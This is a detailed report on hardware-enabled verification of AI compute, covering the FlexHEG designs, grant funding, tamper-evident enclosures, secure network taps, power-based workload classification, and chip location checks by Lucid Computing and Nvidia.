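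Whoever controls the signatures could impose harsher rules on the owner, or withhold updates until the chips stopped working. As a safeguard, the interim report proposes a permanently approved set of minimal rules, perhaps just a limit on cluster size, that any owner could return to. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in the ARIA overview that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose either requiring several major states to approve every rule or having the units only report, without enforcing rules.

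Open source is meant to address the fear of hidden back doors. The guarantee processor is much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so its maker could publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator's secrets. Rival governments could then study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A reviewer who sees only the finished design may miss a deliberate weakness, so they would like the parties to justify each design choice to each other. If that proved impossible, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the unit would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. They suggest that using two processors might raise the overhead from 5% of a chip's cost to 10%.

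Openness is harder for the enclosure. Makers of certified enclosures publish little about how they work, because a description helps an attacker.

### From software to new silicon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to accelerators.

| Option | What changes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the host computer, backed by confidential computing | Quick, and outside firms can write it | The owner can run different software instead, so it can verify use but not prevent it |
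| Firmware | New code for processors already on the chip or board | Needs no new hardware, and the chip runs only signed code | Needs the manufacturer's help; a well-timed voltage disturbance can fool the signature check |
| Retrofitted hardware | A new network card, management module or plug-in device, with an enclosure | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to disconnect from the accelerator, and another supply chain to protect |
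| New silicon | A guarantee processor on the accelerator's own chip | Best access to data and hardest to remove | Slowest to arrive, and useless for chips already sold |

Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card the most promising route for firms outside the chip industry. The card already handles traffic between servers, often with encryption, and buyers can swap it. Amazon puts its own cards into its Nvidia racks. The large cloud companies have custom network systems, though, and Petrie and Aarne expect these would be possible but expensive to change.

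Petrie and Aarne estimate that putting the changes into all leading designs for new silicon would take one to four years. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that an old generation of chips takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. The two steps add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the new chips would have taken over between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, when companies would be building data centres that might still be in use after 2030. By their own figures, only software, firmware or a retrofit could meet that date.

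It is less clear who would buy the units. The overview relied on developers' wish to protect their models and on American export controls to create demand. It cites the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule of January 2025 that required strict security in some foreign data centres. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, which weakened the demand expected from export controls. Ammann and Dalrymple have also made the case for the hardware to Americans, arguing in an essay for IFP that without it, policymakers have to choose between leaving AI unsupervised and intrusive oversight.

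### What the design cannot do

According to the 2024 memo, checks inside the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By 2025 Aarne and Petrie wanted an international body to keep registries of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, because a guarantee processor can only monitor the accelerator beside it and a cheater would use accelerators without guarantee processors. FlexHEG could make inspections less intrusive but could not replace them.

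The device also cannot detect how someone uses an answer. A developer may search a program for security holes to repair them or to exploit them, and the computation is the same. Petrie and colleagues concede that FlexHEG can only enforce distinctions that show up in the computation.

They also built a simple model of whether states would stick to an agreement. It suggests that the agreement is stable under three conditions. Detection must be quick enough that a defector has at most a 75% chance of winning the race. Both sides must put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more. Neither side may value winning at more than about 1.5 times the balance of power. These thresholds match an expected-value calculation. If the balance of power is worth 1, winning 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe nothing, a defector can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost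 the same as the 1 it would get by staying in the agreement. A government that was more confident about winning, or less worried about catastrophe, would expect to do better by leaving. Of the three conditions, hardware can improve only the speed of detection, and states must also believe that detection will be quick.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund round

The first money for prototypes came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. In the second half of 2024 it opened a call for FlexHEG projects, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The memo included an invitation for funders to reuse its wording, and the call repeats several passages almost word for word. The call offered an estimated $1 million to $4 million for components, complete prototypes and paper designs, and for projects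 that tested or challenged the design's assumptions.

SFF mainly wanted prototypes within 12 months, but a project could also end with a published report that set out a design or criticised and revised an existing one. SFF measured progress by technology readiness level, a nine-point scale on which 3 is an early proof of concept and 7 is a prototype working in realistic conditions. Grantees would typically start at 2 to 4 and finish at 6 or 7, with extra money for finishing early. They had to release their work as open source, except for parts such as tamper-evident components, where publication might help an attacker. Companies and individuals could apply only from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so a Chinese company could not have helped build a device that Chinese officials would one day have to trust. Charities from other countries could apply but might face stricter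 conditions.

Four "recommenders" judged the applications. Two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named. SFF uses a method called the S-process, short for simulation process. For every applicant, each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each level of funding. A recommender might think that the first $200,000 would be very valuable to a university laboratory and the next $200,000 much less so. The donors make similar estimates about the recommenders to show how much they want to rely on each one's judgement. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, while everyone discusses and revises their numbers. In this round the donors could also adjust the final sums.

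The method favours projects that at least one recommender strongly supports over projects that all of them mildly like, so the amounts do not reflect the recommenders' average opinion. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant, but none did.

The donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with $2.7 million; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, with $1 million; and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson with $0.4 million. The total came to $4.1 million, slightly above the estimate. These are the recommended grants as the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed them:

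| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
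| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one third) | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |

Three engineering firms, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, received $3,032,000, or 74% of the money. The universities and Mila received 25.5%, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, received the remaining 0.5%. Earendil was the largest recipient, with two grants totaling $1,342,000.

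All of Tallinn's money went to firms, and all of FLI's went to universities and non-profits. Only Borgeson funded all the recipients. SFF does not give a reason for this split, but the most likely one is legal convenience, since an American charity can give to a university more easily than to a company. Tallinn provided 89% of what the firms received, so their budgets would have been very small without his money.

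SFF labelled every grant as general support for either an organisation or a named project. This gives a small firm useful freedom, but outsiders cannot tell from the list which prototype each grant was meant to produce, even though the call had asked applicants for clear completion criteria.

In 2024, Tallinn gave a further $100,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality for Jacob Lagerros to prototype FlexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists this gift separately, under those its Initiative Committee recommended. Petrie and colleagues thank Lagerros in the ARIA overview.

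### Longview's call

Longview Philanthropy, the donor adviser whose view of adversaries set the aim of deterring covert cheats, opened its own call in 2025 and accepted applications until 6 June. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million, and was interested in five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes of hardware-enabled mechanisms
- enclosures that engineers can retrofit to leading Nvidia GPUs
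- attempts to break new and existing security features
- a dedicated organisation to build FlexHEG
- workshops and conferences

Longview Philanthropy's round was much broader than SFF's. FlexHEG was one of five items, and most of the prototypes Longview sought were simpler. It wanted a location check accurate to about 100 to 500 kilometres, offline licensing on current Nvidia GPUs, limits on how fast anyone can copy model weights, and analog sensors that distinguish training from inference. It gave priority to devices that could be in use within one to five years, and preferred firmware updates and retrofits over new chip designs. That preference fits the estimates by Petrie and Aarne that new chips might take nearly eight years. Longview accepted applicants from every country.

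Longview's call was unusually specific about testing. It wanted attackers to examine the secure start-up, key storage and confidential computing of chips such as the H100, and especially to look for flaws that no update can fix. Longview was willing to fund dedicated teams as well as open or invitation-only contests. It also suggested competitions in which some teams build limits on data transfer and others try to get around them. SFF had invited tests of the FlexHEG components, but all its large grants went to universities or organisations that build things.

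For FlexHEG itself, Longview considered seeding a "focused research organisation", a temporary institute with full-time staff and one technical goal. The initial grant would be $2 million to $10 million, the same range as for the entire call, so a fully funded institute could have taken up most of the budget. The aim was a working FlexHEG within two to three years, which implied a first device in 2027 or 2028.

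Longview promised to answer first enquiries within a month and full applications within three, so it probably made most decisions before the end of 2025. The page for the call lists no awards. In its account of 2025, Longview reported directing more than $50 million to over 50 projects and claimed to have "helped catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. That suggests it funded some work in the field, but does not show whom it funded or how much it gave. Its public fund distributed $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. Longview describes six grants from the fund for 2025, on AI policy, talks between the United States and China, and research into AI's capabilities and effects, but none for hardware. It sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects.

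Exact figures are available for the SFF grants of 2024, but confidentiality leaves only a range for Longview's 2025 grants, so the field's total funding can only be estimated. Confidentiality may be sensible for research on how to break into chips.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is another large donor and helped fund RAND's work on verification. Its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has joined Tallinn as a donor in the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That round covers much more of AI safety than verification, from a conference on category theory to a foundation concerned with AI and democracy.

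### The prototypes promised for 2025

In August 2024, developers were already building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts and open-source software. They expected each unit to cost less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues presented the proof of concept as a starting point for other researchers and said it would not meet all the security requirements. The memo rated the components' readiness between 2 and 6 and called for all of them to reach 7 or higher by the end of the effort.

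By April 2025, eight months before the memo's deadline, a FlexHEG prototype could take detailed measurements of power use. A separate group had built a first version of a location check, but it relied on the host computer's processor, which the owner might control. Petrie and Aarne still listed the main parts of the design as future projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of the computation, and automatic checking of rules.

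The 2026 evidence shows useful parts but no finished unit. Gargiulo and Kulp's power classifier does one of the jobs a guarantee processor would need to do, though only on one chip so far. The Secure Gateway Device is still a schematic, and Ansari lists FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research.

The best defence of the prediction is that it was conditional. The memo called for a consolidated effort, but the money went to separate firms and laboratories in grants of at most $1.2 million. Each grantee could make progress on its own component, but the difficult properties of FlexHEG appear only when the components work together, because the enclosure has to protect the interlock and the interlock has to monitor everything the accelerator receives. Longview's idea of a dedicated institute was meant to solve this problem. Money was probably not the only obstacle, though. The interlock has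 to fit hardware that Nvidia and the large cloud companies control, and none of them was a partner in either call.

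## The engineering firms building tamper-resistant devices and data-centre monitors

Three small firms, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, received most of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. They and a few research groups work on enclosures that stop a chip's owner from tampering with it, network taps that record what enters and leaves a data centre, and sensors that measure a chip's power use to infer what it is computing. Perrigo (2026) wrote in the TIME magazine article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that "a small group of engineers" was working on technology that "could make slowing down possible".

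The published papers suggest that verification tools could work. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they were not ready to deploy. He thought a treaty to pause training would for now probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification devices would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

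This section separates three stages of development. A design document describes a device that nobody has built. A laboratory demonstration shows that a method works on real hardware under conditions the researchers chose. A working prototype does its whole job on a server in normal use, ideally while someone else tries to defeat it.

### What is public about the builders

Amodo Design received the largest single grant of the round, $1.2 million. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI lists Thomas Milton as a co-founder of Amodo on his profile page. On 23 October 2026 he gave an interview about verification technology to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, and David (in Somerville) recommends it over his own survey. Amodo's clearest contribution to the published research is the Nvidia H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used for their power measurements. Few policy researchers have a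 data-centre GPU that they are allowed to open and wire to a probe, so a firm that owns one is useful even before it has a product.

TamperSec works on enclosures for accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists these enclosures as one way to verify what accelerators do, alongside trusted execution environments and a small added chip that would monitor traffic to a GPU's memory. The paper cites the firm's own website for the enclosures, and there appears to be no published test of them.

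Earendil received two grants, for a "Security Layers Project" and a "Standards Infrastructure Project". The project names suggest protective hardware and common specifications for it. The technical papers do not appear to discuss any device that Earendil has built.

All three firms are presumably based in one of the four English-speaking countries whose companies could apply to the Fund.

A team listed in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology ventures, says it is designing open, tamper-proof hardware, such as GPUs, that would check its own use against a policy and disable itself after a violation. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised seed money from philanthropists. Demonstrating a device at an event doesn't establish how long it would hold out against an attacker.

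The most detailed public design for a data-centre monitor comes from researchers, not a firm. The *Fingerprinting* paper's first author, Naci Cankaya, belongs to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and to the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab. His four co-authors include people from SaferAI, a non-profit, and RWTH Aachen University.

| Device | Who is behind it | Stage | Published evidence |
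|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure for accelerators | TamperSec | Unclear | The firm's own description |
| Hardware that enforces a policy on itself | Team in the PL Network directory | Prototype, by the team's own account | No measurements |
| Power probe | Gargiulo and Kulp, on Amodo's H200 | Laboratory demonstration | 930 traces from one chip |
| Meter on a building's supply | Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation | Synthetic traces |
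| Network tap | Cankaya and colleagues | Design document | Estimates and a software simulation |

### Sealing a server that gets hot and breaks

Banks have used tamper-sensing boxes for decades, but a box large enough for an AI server is harder to make because its mesh needs far more conducting line. A security module the size of a paperback has a surface of about 0.07 square metres. If the lines in its mesh are 0.3 millimetres apart, the mesh contains about 220 metres of line. A server with eight GPUs might measure 90 by 45 by 35 centimetres, which gives a surface of 1.75 square metres and almost 6 kilometres of line at the same spacing. A break anywhere along it would set off the alarm, whether an attacker or a careless technician caused it.

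Cutting a line in the mesh is easy to detect because the current stops. A patient attacker would instead expose two points on the line, join them with a wire and cut out the part between them. Bridging 10 metres of a 6-kilometre line this way lowers its resistance by about 0.17%. Copper's resistance changes by about 0.4% per degree, so the attack looks like the server cooling by less than half a degree. The designer therefore has to divide the mesh into many short lines and compare neighbours, which warm and cool together. On a 60-metre line, the same bridge would change the resistance by 17%. Shorter lines need more wiring and more measuring circuits, all of which have to be inside the enclosure.

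The circuit that erases the keys after an alarm normally needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that avoids this by measuring its own physical properties at start-up and calculating the key from the results. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the enclosure can no longer calculate the right key, even if the server was off during the drilling. The difficulty is that the measurements also drift with age and temperature, so the calculation has to tolerate that drift but still produce the wrong key if there is a small hole.

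Cooling also requires holes. Eight Nvidia B200 chips give off up to 9.6 kilowatts of heat. Water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at about 14 litres a minute to carry this away. At a moderate speed, that takes an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe each about 14 millimetres wide, which is wide enough for a probe.

A closed loop of coolant with a heat exchanger in the wall would avoid these holes. An ordinary plate exchanger transfers very roughly 3 kilowatts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, so half a square metre would make the chips about 6°C hotter, which is tolerable. But the pump would be inside the sealed box, and pumps wear out.

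GPUs also fail, and repairing them inside sealed hardware may be the worst problem. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would fail about every 260 days, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs about once a month, and a site with 100,000 GPUs about 48 times a day. A restart fixes some of these failures, so the figures are upper limits on how often a technician would need to open the hardware.

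After each repair, someone both governments trust would have to check the server, close the enclosure and issue new keys. Inspectors could not attend dozens of repairs a day at every large site. Sealing each server separately is probably the best compromise, because technicians could then swap the whole box for a sealed spare and send the broken one to a workshop that both sides watch. The operator would pay for the spares.

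O'Gara and colleagues note that many data centres already have video surveillance, which together with seals and visits could catch some tampering. They also expect a clear limit to how thorough inspections can be. An enclosure is useful to the extent that it protects against tampering that inspections would miss. Buyers need to know how long a skilled attacker would take to get in without leaving a trace, but none of the firms appears to have published that figure.

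### A tap that neither side has to trust

Network taps avoid most of these problems because they sit outside the servers. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that engineers can adapt them to any AI data centre and retrofit them at different levels of its network. The *Fingerprinting* design places its tap, the Secure Gateway Device, where the data centre meets the outside world. It works as follows:

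1. A customer's request arrives encrypted, and a gateway in the building decrypts it. The device sits behind the gateway, where the data are readable. No accelerator may have any other connection to the outside.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and sets any padding to zero. Otherwise the operator could hide messages there.
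3. The warden holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message too.
4. A hash processor calculates a fingerprint of the contents of each group of packets. The inspector receives the fingerprints and nothing else.
5. The operator stores the data. If the inspector later picks out a fingerprint, the operator must produce data that match it, and a separate secure facility repeats the computation without showing the data to the inspector.

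The warden in step 2 needs unpredictable replacement values, since an outsider who can guess a connection's sequence numbers may be able to hijack it. But whoever supplied the random numbers could hide a message in them, so each side brings its own generator. Both commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side can steer the result. It compares the numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 0110 from the operator and 1010 from the inspector give 1100. The generators prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them.

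The hash processor belongs to the inspector, so the operator might worry that it leaks more than hashes. A passive optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator also re-times the hashes, in case the processor is signalling through small delays, and the inspector uses a second splitter to confirm that the operator hasn't altered them. Neither side has to trust the components the other supplies, which is an advantage over on-chip mechanisms, where both sides must trust the same chip.

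Only the specification and a Python simulation exist so far. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, some 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues have good reasons to think that engineers can close this gap. Other researchers have built active wardens from network switches that run at 100 gigabits a second, and a single ordinary server in Google's network has processed 37 gigabits a second. Financial and military networks already use the main building blocks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost a few months' wages for a small engineering team, with the parts costing less than the labour.

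Security is a harder problem than speed, though. Nobody has yet attacked the complete device, and the paper calls for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to do so.

### Recomputing a sample, and what still leaks

Inspectors can choose how many fingerprints to check. If the operator has falsified a share *p* of the records, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 0.1%, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching one, however much traffic the site handles. That chance falls to about 0.3% if only one record in a million is false. Shavit's chip inspections use the same kind of calculation and have the same weakness.

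The full data may take up a lot of space. Chatbot services commonly send each token, a word or part of a word, in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes. The *Fingerprinting* paper assumes a site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Such a site would send out 80 gigabytes a second, or nearly 7 petabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

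A more serious problem is that an operator can hide data in a model's answers. Suppose a company secretly trains a new model inside the monitored site and wants to get the weights out. A language model picks each token partly at random from a list of likely candidates, so the company could rig those choices to encode the weights in ordinary replies to customers. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. If nobody checked, the site could send out a one-terabyte model in about 20 minutes.

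Recomputation removes most of this freedom. The inspector's facility uses the same random seed and expects the same tokens. Small differences remain because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In a common number format, 100 million plus 1 rounds back to 100 million. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A GPU handles many customers' requests together, and a different number of requests can change the order. The inspector has to tolerate such mismatches, and the operator can hide about 0.1 bits per token among them. The leak is then:

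200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so stealing the model would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. This assumes the worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the operator controls every answer. Even so, a check that slows a theft from 20 minutes to just over two days isn't good enough for a treaty.

The remedy is to make the arithmetic repeat exactly. Many popular systems can already give identical inference results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released code for a frontier model whose results don't depend on the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. If operators had to log these settings, the inspector could rerun the work on identical chips or on software that imitates them. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest having the warden add enough noise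 to the model's token probabilities to mask the rounding differences. This would add microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to produce each token.

The other leaks are much smaller. An operator who varied the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could send about 19 bits per window, and would need more than a century to move a terabyte. The order in which packets from different customers leave could carry far more, so the warden has to fix that order too. The operator could also leak data by faking hardware failures. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have 96 failures a day. If the operator chose the word at which each answer broke off, each failure could convey 13 bits, or about 150 bytes a day in total.

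That is about the length of a text message, which is enough for a password or a yes-or-no answer. A tap at the edge of the building can stop a secret model from leaving, but it can't stop a secret computation with a short result. It also does nothing about messages hidden in incoming customer requests, or about radio and power-line signals from equipment the operator controls. Cankaya and colleagues propose further taps between the servers to detect the computation itself.

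### Telling training from inference

Sensors and inside taps both have to recognise the kind of work a chip is doing. The only published demonstration on a real accelerator is by Gargiulo and Kulp. Their classifier correctly labelled 97% of five-second power traces from models it had not seen before. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 3% error rate would give an inspector about 520 wrong labels per chip per day, or about 52 million a day across a site with 100,000 chips.

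If the errors were independent, the inspector could greatly reduce wrong verdicts by taking the majority result from eleven windows at a time, which span a little under a minute. A verdict would then be wrong only if at least six windows were wrong, which has a probability of about 0.3 in a million. The same site would produce fewer than 50 wrong verdicts a day, few enough to investigate.

But the errors are almost certainly not independent. If one company's inference software draws power in a pattern that resembles training, it will do so in every window, and voting across windows won't correct the error. A cheater would look for a pattern that the classifier consistently gets wrong. Gargiulo and Kulp's most effective disguise already got past their classifier some of the time. A useful next experiment would repeat the measurements on many chips, with disguises that the classifier's designers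 hadn't seen.

A probe also needs protection, because the owner can move a clamp from an accessible cable to one that feeds a server doing permitted work. The probe would have to go inside the enclosure, where it adds wiring and another part that can fail.

Network traffic offers other clues, but some obvious ones don't work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers counting the chips in each job, since frontier training occupies thousands for many days. Under a treaty, the whole site may in effect have one customer, who can split a large job into small, harmless-looking ones, and the paper rates the method's feasibility as low. Measuring traffic between the chips in a server would be easier and could be set up within a year, but training and inference both use those links heavily, so heavy traffic alone wouldn't show which is running.

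A more promising idea is to control the direction of traffic. An operator could declare that one group of chips holds a model's early layers and another the later ones, with data allowed to travel only from the first group to the second. Tokens would have to be allowed back, because when a model answers a user it feeds each token it produces into its early layers before computing the next, but a token takes up only a few bytes. Training sends far larger corrections back through the layers, so a link that let only tokens return would block it. This scheme would probably need custom networking equipment, and nobody knows how easily an operator could get around it, for example by rearranging which chips hold which layers.

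### Living between grants

A treaty inspector would be the natural buyer for these devices, but none exists. The firms' grants also don't last long. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, Amodo's grant would pay for six people for a year, before buying any equipment, and TamperSec's for about two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted prototypes within 12 months, so most of that money had probably been spent by early 2026.

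Selling to companies is the obvious way for these firms to earn revenue before a treaty exists. TamperSec's website is titled *Securing AI hardware against physical tampering*, which would appeal as much to a cloud company worried about theft as to an arms-control official. The team in the PL Network directory names export controls and safety evaluations among the policies its hardware could enforce, so it doesn't depend on a treaty.

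Commercial sales could change the product, though. A company protecting its model weights will expect to hold the keys, receive the alarms and open the box whenever it likes, while an inspector needs a device that gives the company none of these powers. The mesh, cooling and repair procedure, which are the expensive parts to develop, carry over between the two markets. But a small firm with a paying customer has little reason to assign its few engineers to a version that keeps that customer out, so some of the treaty work would still need a donor.

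For the network tap, "a small team for a few months" could reasonably mean four engineers for six months. That would cost about $400,000 on the same assumption, slightly less than TamperSec's grant.

Secrecy makes the firms' progress difficult to judge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let grantees withhold details of tamper-evident parts, so a firm may have built a good enclosure and have sensible reasons for not describing it. A donor could still hire an outside laboratory to attack the enclosure and publish only the equipment used, the hours spent and whether the attackers reached the key.

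## Chip location checks at Lucid Computing and Nvidia

Location verification is the only kind of AI hardware check that has attracted substantial commercial money. Export-control officials already want to know whether advanced chips are still in the countries that sellers shipped them to, so demand for these checks doesn't depend on a treaty. In November 2026 the start-up Lucid Computing closed a $13 million investment round, about three times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole FlexHEG round. Later that month Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

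### How a ping limits distance

In a location check, a landmark (a server in a known place) sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 500 kilometres. The distance is at most *vt*/2, where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the measured time.

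Detours in the cable, queues in routers and the signing itself all add to *t*. An owner hiding a chip abroad can only add delay, so the chip may look farther from the landmark than it is, but never nearer. Placing an accomplice's computer beside the landmark doesn't help, because it still has to wait for the distant chip's signature. Since the number is random, the owner can't collect signatures in advance either.

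This guarantee holds only if the checker uses a true upper limit for the signal's speed. Radio signals and light in hollow-core fibre travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with such a link could answer from 750 kilometres away in the same 5 milliseconds. Deducting an allowance for signing time is also risky, because each millisecond wrongly deducted lowers the calculated maximum distance by 100 kilometres.

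How useful the result is depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal from Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, even by radio. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, should usually reply faster than that over ordinary cables, which would prove that its chips are not in China. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local landmark in less than a millisecond, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

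The checks take little computing power. Pinging 100,000 chips once an hour takes about 28 pings a second, which one server can handle. Frequent pings also expose a diversion sooner, because a chip in a shipping crate can't respond.

The landmark locates only the key, so a decoy with a stolen key can answer for a chip that is elsewhere. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with a thousand chips would need to extract a thousand keys. But a leak of the manufacturer's records could expose many keys at once. An inspector who opened a sample of the registered servers would find the decoys.

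### From the H100 prototype to Lucid's receipts

The early H100 demonstration, which used Google's servers as landmarks, showed that timing can be used to check the location of chips already on sale. It was much weaker evidence that such checks work against a hostile owner. One early location check depended on the host computer's processor. If the owner controls that processor and it holds the signing key, the owner can copy the key without attacking the GPU.

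Lucid Computing, founded in December 2024, has fifteen employees and sells a broader product. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a customer's job runs inside trusted execution environments on Intel server processors and recent Nvidia GPUs. Each time the model produces an answer, the system issues a signed receipt, called an AI Passport, that identifies the model, gives the results of any policy checks, and includes an attestation of the machine. Lucid also keeps a registry of enrolled chips and checks their locations with its own landmarks. Its software relates the results to European data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and American export rules.

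A company that has promised to keep its customers' data in the European Union could show an auditor such receipts as evidence. The auditor would have to trust Intel and Nvidia for the keys and the protected environments, and Lucid for the registry and the landmarks. Nexithon notes that the guarantees are strongest when one operator controls the whole system, which helps explain why Lucid also rents out its own computing cluster. Lucid issues the receipts for that cluster itself, so only the chipmakers' signatures are independent of the seller.

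Lucid's researchers acknowledge that the system can attest only enrolled hardware. Smugglers would not enrol theirs, so the product suits customers who want to prove compliance, and it helps against smuggling only if a seller or a government makes enrolment compulsory.

Lucid's investors include Juniper Ventures, Lionheart Ventures, Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, so part of the money comes from people who already care about AI safety. But a French property-media group also invested $249,992 for 0.24% of the company, which implies a total value of about $104 million if the round filled. Philanthropic grants are rarely as large as the amount Lucid raised, and Amodo Design's grant was less than a tenth of it.

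At $200,000 per person per year, $13 million would pay Lucid's staff for a little over four years. The company plans to spend some of it on a dedicated verification cluster and on first deployments with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and public agencies. Lucid has signed its first commercial contracts, but its revenue so far comes from engineering services and renting out computing power. It is still uncertain whether customers will pay for the receipts alone.

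### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia could reach far more chips than any start-up because it makes them and holds their cryptographic keys. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional software update that Nvidia had demonstrated privately. The update used the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's newest GPUs and estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell generation and was exploring support for older chips.

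The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Most of these readings help operators find faults and idle chips, which gives them a reason unrelated to smuggling to install the program. The service's dashboard also shows where each GPU is running.

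Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to verify each chip's identity. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, it checks the chip's firmware against Nvidia's root certificates, using Nvidia's own remote attestation service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists this feature for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. On a Hopper server, an operator who altered the monitoring program could in principle report chips that were no longer there.

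Nvidia has made the software compulsory in steps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Their operators will use the data to show American export officials which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how auditors would check locations. It is unclear whether audits will rely on timed, signed replies or on something operators could more easily falsify.

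The software cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, attributes this to concern about back doors. Jacobs also doubted that an opt-in tool would do much against smuggling. The new requirement partly addresses this doubt. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that won't enrol, but this is a weak threat to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

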